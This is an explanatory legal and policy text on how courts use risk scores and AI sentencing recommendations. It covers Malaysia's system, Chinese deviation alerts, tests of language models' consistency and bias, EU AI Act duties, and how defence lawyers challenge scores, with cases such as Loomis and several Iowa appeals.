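Rules such as Virginia's 2025 statute rely on a human making the decision, but a judge may give a number too much weight without realising it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges and jurors showed anchoring, where a number pulls a decision towards it. These include a 2006 study of how irrelevant numbers affect experts' sentencing decisions. They also cite a 2012 study that used mistakes in calculating guideline sentences in real cases, and describe its results as consistent with anchoring. If judges can anchor on a miscalculated guideline, they might also anchor on a miscalculated risk score.

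Experiments can isolate the effect of a number because they keep the rest of the case the same. They are less useful for estimating the size of that effect in a real hearing, where lawyers argue about the number and a person's liberty is at stake. Participants in laboratory studies of risk tools, who are usually not judges, did not simply defer to the advice. In one study they changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases. But research on automation bias in other fields suggests that workload matters, so a judge with forty cases in a morning may behave differently from someone with one case and no deadline.

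Virginia's judges treated nearly identical defendants differently depending on which side of a cut-off the defendants fell, so the recommendation did influence the judges. They also rejected most of the recommendations for leniency. These findings are compatible because a court can rely too much on recommendations in some cases and too little in others, and the average may then look like no effect.

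A high override rate also doesn't show that human oversight works. Evidence of that would be judges overriding wrong scores more often than right ones. The study of bail judges comes close to testing this for pretrial release, but the Virginia studies did not test it for sentencing. Such a test would be hard to do, because a judge may reject an accurate score for good reasons unrelated to risk. Until someone does one, it is reasonable to expect judges to catch some errors, but the form still needs to be checked.

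### Warning signs in a court's own records

A court doesn't need a research team to notice some kinds of failure. If it keeps basic records, it can look for four patterns.

Judges may override a tool mostly in one direction. Garrett and Monahan describe a 2016 newspaper review of more than 1,500 pretrial cases in Chicago, which found that judges went against the risk tool 85 percent of the time. For gun possession, judges set bail for 98 percent of suspects, while the tool recommended it for about 5 percent. Either the judges or the tool was badly wrong about gun cases, and the court needed to find out which. One-sided overrides can also have an innocent cause, such as a lack of treatment places or a settled view that young people deserve leniency.

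Overrides may also vary with the defendant's race. The simplest check is to compare how often judges refuse leniency to black and white defendants with the same recommendation, but this comparison can mislead. In this invented example, the form recommended an alternative for 200 black and 200 white defendants.

| Guideline sentence | Refusals, black defendants | Refusals, white defendants |
|---|---|---|
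| Jail | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| Prison | 96 of 120 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| **All** | **120 of 200 (60%)** | **90 of 200 (45%)** |

The overall racial gap in refusals is 15 percentage points, but it disappears when the court compares people facing the same kind of sentence. Judges refused alternatives in more serious cases, and more of the black defendants had such cases. This doesn't rule out unequal treatment earlier in the process, because policing and charging decisions help determine who faces prison.

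In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that black defendants' sentences were about 27 percent longer when only the score was held constant. Also controlling for the guideline sentence and the judge reduced the gap to about 12 percent. A court that finds a remaining gap of that size should read the case files.

If judges follow 98 percent of recommendations, they may be checking carefully and finding few problems, or they may not be checking at all. To investigate, the court can recalculate a random sample of scores from the original files. If several scores are wrong and the judges followed the resulting recommendations anyway, the high agreement rate suggests poor checking. Where judges write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, the court can also see how often they would have agreed with the recommendation without seeing it.

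Judges' written reasons may simply repeat a risk label. Kentucky required written reasons from judges who imposed cash bail despite a low or moderate score, and Garrett and Monahan report that some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". At sentencing, the equivalent is "high risk to reoffend". A useful reason includes a specific fact, such as a completed treatment programme or a threat to a witness, and where the judge learned it.

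Some decisions that look arbitrary in the data have good explanations. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The researchers fitted simple formulas to each magistrate's decisions, but for some magistrates the formulas left as many as a third unexplained. When they read the records of a sample of the unexplained cases, every one involved a data error, a charge outside the county or a detail missing from the database. A court should therefore read the file before concluding that an override was careless or biased.

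### What to log and count

For each case in which a recommendation was available, the court should record:

- the tool and its version, the answers, the score and the recommendation
- whether the form was missing, and who prepared it
- any correction to the answers, and whether it came before or after the sentence
- the guideline range, the sentence and whether there was a plea agreement
- whether the judge followed the recommendation and, if not, whether the sentence was harsher or more lenient
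- the main fact behind an override, with its source
- whether a suitable programme had a place available
- the defendant's age, gender and race

Most of this information is already in the presentence report or the judgment. The main additions are the reason for an override and whether a programme was available, and a clerk could record both on a short form.

Once or twice a year, the court should count how often forms were missing, how often judges followed the recommendation, and how many overrides were harsher or more lenient than recommended. It should compare override rates by race, age and gender among people with the same recommendation and a similar guideline range. It should also compare the results with earlier years, because experience in Virginia and Kentucky suggests that judges' initial response may not last.

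Counts for individual judges need more caution. If a judge refused alternatives to 12 of 20 black defendants and 9 of 20 white defendants, the percentages would be the same as in the overall row of the example, but chance could easily explain the difference. Several years of data would help, as would an analysis by someone outside the court. Garrett and Monahan recommend giving independent researchers access to the data.

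A court can also check how some of its overrides turned out. In 2016, Virginia's judges gave alternative sentences to 941 people with higher-risk scores. The state could compare the share of them convicted of a new felony within three years with the usual rate for higher-risk people, which was about 40 percent in an earlier validation study. A much lower rate would suggest that the judges had chosen well, although the alternative sentences themselves might have helped. Harsher overrides are more difficult to assess, because people in custody have little chance to show that they would have stayed out of trouble.

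## Reviewing recommended sentence lengths from case databases and language models

A recommended prison term comes from earlier cases that matched the current one on the facts in the database, so the reviewer mostly has to find out how similar those cases really were. Unlike a risk score, the recommendation does not predict an outcome that anyone could check later.

### How the software arrives at a term

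Someone turns the case into a set of features, such as the charge, the quantity of drugs, any injuries and the defendant's record. The software then either retrieves past cases with similar features or applies a formula that its developers fitted to thousands of earlier cases. It returns a sentence length, a range of lengths or a list of cases. Lim (2021) points out in *Judicial Decision-Making and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that some fitted models are much easier to explain than others. A lawyer can follow a simple decision tree question by question, but a large neural network combines factors at so many levels that even a diagram may not help.

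Some research models copy the steps a Chinese judge is meant to follow. The model in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) begins with the legal starting point for the offence, builds up to a baseline sentence and then adjusts it. A reviewer can see how much each step added to the sentence, but not whether the addition was justified. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025), which drew on about 97,000 Chinese injury judgments, also allows for a judge's discretion of 20 percent of the calculated sentence or two months, whichever is larger. The two-month figure came from interviews with judges.

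Language models now do some of the coding of cases. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), Qwen3-8B picked out the sentencing factors, and three legal experts rated its work in 200 cases. The paper also tested whether another model could do the rating, and Qwen3-32B's ratings agreed reasonably well with the experts'. That agreement is useful for research, but it doesn't show that the factors are right in a particular case. A defence lawyer should ask for the list of factors and check it against the file, just as she would check the answers behind a risk score.

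Past sentences also need coding. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle Chinese judgments, has them record a suspended prison term by its length and ignore the probation period, so 12 months in prison and a suspended 12-month term would both count as 12. If a court imposed one combined sentence for several offences, the model records the combined term, so a sentence for theft and assault could later serve as a comparison for theft alone. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) converted different punishments to one scale by counting life imprisonment as 400 months and two months of public surveillance as one month in prison. Researchers need some rule of this kind, but a reviewer in court should ask which rule the system uses, because the cases behind a median of 12 months could include many people who never went to prison.

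### Why accuracy means agreement with past sentences

A developer's claim that a sentence-length system is 90 percent accurate means that the system's recommendations were usually close to the sentences judges had imposed. No later event can show that 14 months was right and 11 was wrong. If judges had been too harsh on a certain group for years, a system that reproduced their sentences exactly would score higher than a fairer one.

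This problem remains even when the rules should produce an exact answer. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests whether language models can work out the offence level in US federal cases, a number that largely determines the guideline range. It takes the answers it treats as correct from the lawyers' sentencing memoranda, preferring the government's when available. A model could therefore be marked wrong for agreeing with a defence lawyer who was right.

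A model can also learn undesirable patterns from past decisions. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) trained a model on past US court decisions and then changed one fact about a defendant at a time. The predictions depended most on legally relevant facts and least on protected traits such as race. But the model predicted that courts would find probable cause more often for black defendants and impose ankle monitoring more often on younger ones. The study did not cover sentence length, but the same test would work for it, and a court could require a supplier to run it.

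A system's measured accuracy can rise because judges are using it. If they follow its recommendations, their sentences enter the database and match its output, so it scores better on the next test even though sentencing has not improved. A court can avoid this by marking every sentence imposed after a recommendation and leaving those cases out of the test.

Past sentences are still useful. Two people who committed the same crime in the same circumstances should receive similar sentences, and a judge cannot achieve that without knowing what sentences colleagues impose. Past practice is good evidence of which sentence would be consistent, but a judge needs other reasons to think that sentence is deserved.

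### Malaysia's system and the case of Denis Modili

Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak were among the first in the world to use such a system to recommend sentences. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, developed it with the judiciary. On 19 February 2020 a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, used it in two drug cases, as Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reported. The system drew on cases from 2014 to 2019 and at first covered only drug possession and rape.

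Denis Modili had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The system recommended 10 months in prison. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for less than five. He argued that the court should consider only the material presented to it, and that the system violated the constitution's guarantees of liberty and equality before the law. He said the recommendation might still influence the decision, even though the court was free to ignore it. According to New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), Kakayun replied that the system would help her and that its data came from what the defence and prosecution had argued. She sentenced Modili to 12 months.

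Her reply did not fully answer the objection. The two sides had argued about Modili, but neither had presented the earlier cases from which the system derived its 10 months, so Ismail had no way to argue that those cases were more serious than his client's.

The other defendant that day, Christopher Mainol, had 0.16 grams, sixteen times as much as Modili. The system recommended nine months for him, one month less than for Modili, and Kakayun imposed it. Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence, which could have counted against him. But the staff had also entered each man's age, employment and socio-economic details. Mainol was 26, and Modili was a 43-year-old father of seven. The recommendations did not show whether the difference came from a legal factor or from one of these personal details.

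The length of the new sentence alone also didn't show how much extra time Modili would spend in prison. He had been serving his earlier sentence since mid-December, and the new one ran alongside it. Counting from the hearing and ignoring any early release, the five-month term his lawyer wanted would have added no time, because it would have ended in July and the earlier sentence expired in August. The term he received added about six months.

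According to a former judge quoted in The Sun's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge*, the system attached a probability of 54 percent to its recommended sentence of 10 months. That could mean that just over half of similar cases ended in sentences of about 10 months, or it could be the model's estimate of how likely a judge was to choose that term. Under either reading, the figure is not the probability that 10 months was the right sentence.

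Kakayun went above the recommendation to deter other offenders. The High Court later reduced the sentence without giving reasons, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026). The country's best-known case on the subject therefore gives no guidance on Ismail's constitutional argument or on how a judge should treat a recommendation.

Later cases have not helped much either. In 2021 a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur fined a man RM1,800 for causing hurt, although the system had suggested between RM800 and RM1,000. In 2025 the High Court heard an appeal from a man sentenced to 10 months, the term the system had recommended, for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. He argued that the sentence was excessive. The court upheld it because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology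 and Justice, the court reviewed the magistrate's reasoning without considering the quality of the recommendation.

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, found that judges in the two states followed the recommendation in a third of cases. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that in the other cases, judges gave some lighter sentences because of mitigating facts and some heavier ones to deter crime. This doesn't suggest that judges followed the recommendations blindly, but Ismail, who worried about inexperienced magistrates in particular, told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge."

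The developer removed race from the system to reduce bias, but the version introduced on the Malaysian peninsula in 2021 still uses nationality, occupation and marital status, any of which can be linked to race. It also bases its sentence ranges on past cases from Sabah and Sarawak. A lawyer in Kuala Lumpur can reasonably ask why sentencing patterns in those states should guide a sentence on the peninsula, especially if local judges have usually been more lenient.

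The system's defenders reasonably argue that it can make sentencing more consistent. David Wong, then the chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said that people everywhere complain when one court imposes a year in prison and another only a fine. He added that a defendant who learns the likely sentence can reconsider a guilty plea, which is useful if the estimate is sound. If the comparison cases are wrong, the defendant decides on bad information. The same can happen when Chinese prosecutors use software to propose a sentence.

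### Chinese alerts and Korean plans

Chinese courts use past cases through similar-case searches and deviation alerts. A similar-case search gives the judge earlier judgments to read. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required these searches in some cases, including those without clear or uniform rules. A deviation alert compares the judge's draft sentence with the range the software predicts, and warns the judge or a supervisor if the draft falls far outside that range. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court said that courts may use AI results only for reference and that AI must not decide cases in place of judges.

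An alert appears after the judge has reached a view, so it cannot anchor that view as a recommendation shown at the start can. It may also expose a mistake, such as counting the same injury twice. But if a supervisor also sees the alert, the easiest way for the judge to avoid questions is to move the sentence towards the average. Alerts also miss wrong sentences that are close to the average. The judge should record any alert and what changed because of it, since the defence cannot respond to an alert it does not know about.

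South Korea is at an earlier stage. In August 2025 an advisory committee recommended that courts gradually introduce AI to support sentencing, provided that its fairness and reliability were verified and judges made the final review (MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025)). The Supreme Court of Korea adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025. Its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending (Choi and Oh's *Governing adjudication with AI* (2026)). In February 2026 the courts began piloting a more modest system, which helps judges and staff find statutes and precedents (Financial News' *AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026)).

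The Korean courts should keep sentence recommendations separate from risk assessment. If one program recommended a term based on both past sentences and a risk estimate, a judge could not tell how many months came from each, and no one could enforce a rule against using risk to lengthen a sentence.

Choi and Oh reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study had authors from both professions, and no legal article evaluated a Korean model. Choi and Oh want developers to predict guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence in three separate stages. Separate stages would help with review, because a model that picks the wrong provision will also start from the wrong sentencing range, and a reviewer who sees only the predicted sentence may not notice.

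They also recommend starting with models whose factors a lawyer can read, along with methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, so that a judge might see that a weapon added four months. *Beyond black boxes and biases* goes further and proposes a separate AI system for each sentencing factor. One system might assess only the harm to the victim, and a judge could check that assessment by itself. This makes each assessment easier to dispute, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the assessments into a sentence, which is usually what the lawyers are arguing about.

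### Checking the comparison cases

The reviewer should ask for the cases behind a recommended term, with enough detail to find and read each judgment. In an invented example, a man commits a robbery without a weapon, and the system retrieves 40 robberies with a median sentence of 14 months. His lawyer reads the judgments and finds that the robber was armed in 12 of the cases.

| Comparison cases | Number | Median sentence |
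|---|---|---|
| All retrieved cases | 40 | 14 months |
| With a weapon | 12 | 22 months |
| Without a weapon | 28 | 11 months |

Without the 12 armed robberies, the median falls to 11 months. The three-month difference is larger than the 2.8 months (20 percent of 14) that the Chinese injury model would allow for a judge's discretion. The mistake probably arose because the database had no field for weapons. If so, the same error will affect every unarmed robber until someone adds that field.

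The prosecutor should then check the remaining 28 cases. Perhaps this victim broke an arm, while only five of the 28 victims had any injury. Five cases are too few for a reliable median, but the prosecutor can still argue that 11 months is too low for this robbery. The lawyers could keep excluding cases until each had a handful that supported the sentence they wanted. To prevent that, both sides should choose the relevant facts before they look at the sentences, and give the judge the median before and after each exclusion.

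Several other problems can distort the list. Some of the sentences may be suspended, cover additional offences, or date from before a change in the maximum penalty. An appeal court may have reduced others after the database recorded them. The reviewer should also look at the spread of the sentences. If the middle half of the 28 sentences ran from 8 to 15 months, a term of 14 months would be on the high side but not unusual, and a judge could justify it with a fact about the robbery.

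In federal cases, American lawyers can compare a recommended sentence with past ones using Judiciary Sentencing Information, a free online tool run by the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The user enters the guideline for the offence, the offence level and the criminal history category. The tool returns the number of matching defendants over the last five fiscal years, the share who went to prison, and their average and median terms. It leaves out people who received a lower sentence for helping prosecutors.

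The average and median cover only defendants who went to prison. If 30 of 100 matching defendants received probation and the other 70 had a median of 12 months in prison, the tool shows 12 months, although the median for all 100 would be lower. A defence lawyer should therefore also quote the share who avoided prison. The tool also doesn't match defendants on age, role or harm beyond what the guidelines count. Its great advantage is that the exclusions are public, so a lawyer can explain them to the judge and use the commission's published data to make a different comparison.

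### What happens when someone asks a language model

A general-purpose language model may suggest a term without retrieving any cases, so the reviewer may have no list to check. The reviewer then has to test the answer by changing the question. Recent experiments show what to look for, though many of them concern tasks other than sentencing.

The simplest test of a language model's recommendation is to ask for it again in different words. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 language models that were grading other text, on 880 items. It measured how often each model gave the same answer when the request was repeated unchanged, then how much this agreement fell when the wording changed. Agreement fell on all four tasks, and by far the most on the one that required an answer on an ordered scale (0.181, against 0.057 for the next largest drop). Sentence lengths also lie on an ordered scale, so this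 result is a reason for concern, though the size of the drop may differ in criminal cases.

Irrelevant traits can change the recommended sentence as well. In 2025, *LLMs on Trial* tested GLM 4, a Chinese model, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. It examined 25 traits in one category for unfair influence and found that nine had a statistically significant effect on sentence length. Chance alone would produce two or three such results under this lenient test, so the model probably responded to some facts it should have ignored. Asking the same question again would not have revealed the problem, because the setting suppressed random variation.

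The evidence on irrelevant numbers is more encouraging. In a 2006 experiment, legal professionals who saw a higher number on a pair of dice gave sentences averaging 7.81 months, compared with 5.28 months for those who saw a lower number. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) repeated the task with an AI decision model called Jev. The higher number raised Jev's average sentence from 6.25 to 6.55 months, an increase of about nine days, compared with about two and a half months for the legal professionals. This result covers only one model and one case, and the answers could only range from 3 to 9 months. Dice are also easy to recognise as irrelevant, so a prosecutor's proposed sentence would be a harder test. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a 2025 study that did find anchoring in a language model's judgments.

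A recommended sentence may depend as much on the choice of model as on the facts of the case. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had several models play jurors and measured whether a statement from the defendant changed the severity of the verdict. With Gemini 3 Flash, the statement reduced severity in 15 percent of cases and increased it in 5 percent. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 9 percent each. The statement made no difference in most cases with either model. The study measured verdicts rather than prison terms, but the weight given to a defendant's remorse or explanation should not depend on which model a clerk happens to use.

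A model should also change its answer when a relevant fact changes. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) altered the facts of Chinese cases and checked whether each system updated which statutes it applied. The best system, which combined language models with formal logic, scored 62.56 percent, and the general-purpose models did worse. A reviewer can run an equivalent test on the unarmed robber's case by adding a weapon and seeing whether the suggested term rises. If it stays at 14 months, the model has probably not taken the weapon into account.

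A reviewer can combine these tests. In an invented case, a clerk asks a model the same question 20 times and gets terms of 12 to 15 months. Rewording the question widens the range to 9 to 18 months, and changing only the defendant's nationality then raises the median by two months. The judge should not use the answer, since even the wording of the question can double it. Asking the model how confident it is would be a poor substitute for these tests. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites 2024 research in which the probabilities behind a model's first word disagreed with its written answer more than 60 percent of the time.

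The other danger is that language models invent legal authorities, as has already happened in prosecutors' filings. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Place Matters* (2025) put everyday legal questions to three models and found that only 0.5 percent of answers cited a main law that did not exist. However, 88.5 percent of the main laws cited were statutes and similar rules, and just 1.4 percent were cases. On a Japanese bar exam task, *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 15 percent of references to statutes were false, compared with 67 percent of references to precedents. The figure for precedents is more relevant here because sentencing comparisons depend on them.

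Newer models do not necessarily cite more accurately. When the Japanese researchers supplied examples and the text of the law, 23 percent of o3's references were false, compared with 5 percent for the older Claude 3 Opus. Current models may do better, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents that cited invented legal authorities in April 2026. If a model says that courts usually impose 14 months for a robbery like this one, the reviewer should look up every case it names. If it names none, the claim deserves no more weight than a guess.

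### Rules for judges

Under Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, software that helps a judicial authority apply the law to a concrete set of facts is high-risk. A system that recommends a sentence to a judge fits that description well. A tool that searches for similar cases is harder to classify, because the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, and a supplier might claim the exemption. A general chatbot that a judge opens on their own initiative is harder still, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

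Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A judge who receives only a figure such as "14 months" could disregard it but could hardly understand the system's limits, so a supplier would probably have to provide the comparison cases or something equally informative. EU legislators have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

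Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects them. The court or agency that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This could give a European defendant a fuller explanation than Loomis received in Wisconsin. But the right applies only if the decision is based on the output, so a judge who says the sentence would have been the same anyway may have no duty under Article 86 to explain anything. The article is also outside the chapter on high-risk duties, so a lawyer should check its effective date separately.

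Article 5 of the Act also bans risk scores that predict someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The FAIR-PReSONS project is building a tool for judges that predicts reoffending, using data from Greece, Portugal and Bulgaria. Its paper, *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction*, relies on the exception for tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts directly linked to criminal behaviour. A conviction is such a fact, but occupation and education, which the project also plans to include, are much harder to fit within the exception.

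UNESCO's 2025 guidelines on AI in courts and tribunals call for human oversight, among other principles, but are not binding. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Malaysia had not formally adopted them by July 2026. Six years after Modili's sentence, Malaysia also had no specific rules on AI in criminal cases and no compulsory training for judges. The Malaysian Bar advised lawyers in 2025 not to use generative AI to predict case outcomes or verify case law, and not to enter confidential information. A defence lawyer who follows this advice cannot use a chatbot to predict a client's sentence, although the magistrate may consult a system that recommends one.

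India's Supreme Court has proposed a much stricter approach. Its draft regulations of June 2026 would forbid using AI to sentence anyone or to produce any risk scores, and no authority could relax the ban, according to Tim Green (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*. The draft would still allow AI for legal research. If the final version keeps both provisions, Indian courts will have to decide whether using a program to find 40 similar robberies counts as legal research, and whether the program violates the ban if it also reports that their median sentence was 14 months.

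## Challenging a recommendation in court and a tool in public

A defence lawyer who finds a mistake in a recommendation needs to raise it before the judge passes sentence. Appeal courts usually refuse to hear an objection to a score if nobody raised that objection at the hearing, and they rarely disturb a sentence within the legal range. Most challenges therefore succeed or fail in the short period between the presentence report and the sentencing hearing.

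### The order of a challenge

1. **Object in writing.** The lawyer should do this as soon as the report arrives. In Iowa, for example, the defendant may file a denial or refutation of anything in the report, and the law makes that document part of the report.
2. **Ask for the completed assessment.** If the judge refuses, the refusal may itself be a ground of appeal, as it was for John Walls in Kansas.
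3. **Correct the answers.** The judge needs a document for each disputed answer and the score that results from the correction.
4. **Offer expert evidence on validity.** An expert can explain whom the researchers tested the tool on, how well it predicted and what its makers designed it to do.
5. **Object to improper use.** If the prosecutor cites the score as a reason for a longer term in a state that forbids this, the lawyer should say so before the judge responds.
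6. **Ask for findings.** The judge should rule on each disputed answer and state what part the score played.

Corrections come before expert evidence because they are cheaper and may settle the matter. In the invented burglary case, corrections based on two court documents lowered the defendant's risk rating from high to medium, and no expert was needed.

The last step is easy to forget once the judge has announced a sentence. In US federal courts, Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the judge to rule on a disputed part of the report, or to state that no ruling is necessary because the matter will not affect the sentence. A lawyer in a state court can ask for the same thing. The burglar's lawyer might say (the wording is invented):

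> "We ask the court to find that the correct score is 6. If the court makes no finding, we ask it to confirm that it will not use the score."

Either answer helps the defendant. The judge must correct the score or give it up, and an appeal court can later see which.

### The expert in Loomis

Eric Loomis had a qualified expert, but the trial judge heard the expert's testimony almost 17 months after sentencing Loomis. The judge passed sentence on 12 August 2013. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing in June 2014, and his expert, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified on 6 January 2015. *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, by Loomis's lawyer in the state's Supreme Court (Rosenberg, 2015), summarises the testimony.

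Thompson explained that COMPAS began as a way for corrections departments to plan budgets and choose community programmes, and he had no objection to corrections staff using it for those purposes. He compared it to car insurance. An insurer charges teenage boys with poor grades more because they have more accidents as a group. This helps the insurer set aside enough money, but it does not show how a particular boy drives. He also said the developer had built the American version on people from New York, Michigan and California, and nobody had finished checking it in Wisconsin.

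In another comparison, he said that even if 95 percent of defendants who go to trial are convicted, a court could not skip the next trial on the ground that the defendant is 95 percent likely to be guilty. The comparison is imperfect because a trial concerns a past event, which evidence about the individual can often establish, while a judge considering public safety has to make some kind of forecast.

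Thompson's most useful point for a sentencing judge was that the scores for general and violent reoffending depended only on age at first offence, current age and criminal history, all of which the judge already had. (The Wisconsin Supreme Court, citing Northpointe's guide, described a slightly longer list that included criminal associates and drug use.) If the judge had heard Thompson's point before passing sentence, he would have had good reason to doubt that the scores "reinforced" anything.

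The State called no witnesses and did not object to Thompson's report. It argued only that the judge had not relied on COMPAS and that any reliance was harmless. The judge rejected Loomis's request at the end of the same hearing. By then he had already explained the sentence and was deciding whether to undo it.

Thompson's evidence may have helped later defendants more. The Supreme Court repeated his insurance comparison, and three of the five cautions it ordered (on group data, local testing and the tool's intended purpose) match his testimony.

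Some of this was available in 2013 without an expert. Two researchers reviewed COMPAS for California's corrections department in 2007. They found no sound evidence that different assessors would give the same person the same rating, or that the tool predicted reoffending among California's prisoners, and they could not recommend using it for individuals. A fair memorandum would also have cited the department's more favourable 2010 study. Together, the two studies would have given the judge a reason for caution before sentencing.

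The same request for a new hearing did lead to the correction of another mistake. When sentencing Loomis in a separate case on the same day, the judge had wrongly said that Loomis's sale of prescription pills led to someone's death. The State conceded the error, both sides proposed a modified sentence and the judge imposed it. A false statement of fact is fairly easy to correct after sentencing if both sides accept that it is false, but they seldom reach that kind of agreement when a tool's validity is in doubt.

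### Objecting in time

Iowa's courts have dealt with this problem repeatedly. In one case, Sean Gordon, 24, pleaded guilty to sexual abuse of a 14-year-old. His presentence report included scores from two risk tools, one rating him an average risk and the other a high risk. When the judge asked about the report, Gordon's lawyer objected to one recommendation about custody but not to the scores. The judge sentenced Gordon to up to ten years in prison.

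On appeal, Gordon argued for the first time that the tools violated due process because he could not challenge their scientific validity. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), in an opinion by Justice Wiggins, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to decide the point. A defendant who did not object earlier can still challenge an improper sentencing factor on appeal, but only if the court can tell that the factor is improper without more evidence. Here the judges knew nothing about the tools. They also thought it would be unfair to the State to overturn a sentence on a ground the trial judge never had a chance to consider.

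This rule is sensible for questions of validity, since an appeal court cannot hold its own trial of a risk instrument. But it puts a heavy burden on a lawyer who may have only a few weeks and no money for an expert. Gordon's lawyer could at least have asked why the two tools disagreed, since that required only the report.

The court applied the same rule that day to Montez Guise, who had pleaded guilty to burgling his former girlfriend's apartment. Under the plea agreement, the State recommended a suspended sentence with probation. Guise's presentence report devoted one sentence to the Iowa Risk Revised (IRR) tool, which indicated that he should have intensive supervision. His lawyer did not object. The judge cited that risk level in rejecting the agreement and sent Guise to prison for up to ten years, even though the tool's recommendation was about how to supervise him in the community.

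Gordon and Guise could still bring a separate action claiming ineffective assistance of counsel. That requires proof that the lawyer failed in a duty and that the failure harmed the client. In a separate opinion in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), Justice Brent Appel wrote that by 2017 a reasonably competent lawyer should have known the established criticisms of risk tools, because a quick computer search would have found them. He also suggested that Guise's lawyer may have chosen not to draw attention to a passing reference. If that was a deliberate strategy, Guise's claim could fail.

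Appel's main concern was that the report gave a conclusion without supporting figures. He compared this to DNA evidence, where Iowa law does not allow a witness to report a match without giving the probability of a random match. He also recalled that the FBI promoted a method of matching bullets to a particular box for more than a decade, often without explaining how little a match meant. The DNA rule applies at trial and does not bind a sentencing judge, but a lawyer can use the comparison to ask for the reoffending rate behind a risk label.

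### Proving that the score is wrong

A timely objection without evidence usually fails too. The Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024) allows a judge to consider a risk assessment if the defendant knew about it and presented no evidence of "some actual unsoundness in it". The prosecution does not first have to show that the tool works.

Ryan Allen's case shows how much evidence it can take to challenge a recommendation. Allen broke into a Dairy Queen through the roof and threatened the employee who found him at the safe. At his second sentencing hearing, the judge had to decide how much of his ten-year term he must serve before he could be released. The IRR listed his employment as "unsatisfactory, or unemployed, or unemployable", although he was working 96 hours every two weeks as a prison barber, at 58 cents an hour. His lawyer objected and argued that the correct answer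 would put Allen in a lower category for future victimisation. The State asked for a minimum of 70 percent, the defence asked for 50, and the judge chose 60.

Allen lost his appeal in *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025), in an opinion by Presiding Judge Greer. The judges did not know whether the employment item was meant to count prison work. Since the tool helps to set the level of supervision in the community, they thought the item might count only work done in the community, and Allen had been unemployed before his arrest. It was up to him to prove otherwise. The scoring manual might have answered the question. The appeal court also found that the sentencing judge had understood the point about his job and had reduced the minimum partly because of his progress in prison.

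Allen had two more complaints, which the court refused to consider because his lawyer had not raised them at the hearing. He had received two points for "two or more current counts" although he faced only one, and four points for a probation revocation about twenty years old. The two points look like a mistake that anyone could have found by comparing the form with the charge. The four points might have been correct, depending on the manual.

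In Kansas, Khamry Stone, who had pleaded no contest to drug possession and trespass, objected in time to her LSI-R score but could not show what it should have been. She disputed several answers because the score determined who would supervise her probation. According to the Kansas Court of Appeals in *State v. Stone* (2021), her lawyer offered no witness who knew how to score the instrument and proposed no alternative total. Her score was 37 and the cut-off was 23, so she needed to lower it by about 14 points. The trial judge observed that her lawyer's arguments, if accepted, would have raised the score.

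Four years earlier, Walls had won the right to see the whole assessment. Stone's case shows that a lawyer also has to understand it. If an expert is too expensive, the lawyer can ask to question the officer who completed the form, going through it item by item with the manual.

Defendants have had more success with complaints that a judge had too little risk information. Allen got his second hearing because the Iowa Court of Appeals (2023) found that the first judge had set the minimum without the validated risk assessment that state law required. That error was visible in the record, so Allen did not need to prove anything about how the tool worked. The new hearing reduced his minimum from 65 to 60 percent, a difference of six months.

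### What an appeal court will reconsider

Wisconsin's appeal courts decide constitutional questions, such as whether the use of COMPAS violates due process, without deferring to the trial judge. They defer much more on the sentence itself, overturning it only for an "erroneous exercise of discretion", which means that the judge did not explain the reasoning, relied on facts outside the record or applied the law wrongly. An appeal judge who would have chosen probation cannot reverse a prison sentence for that reason alone.

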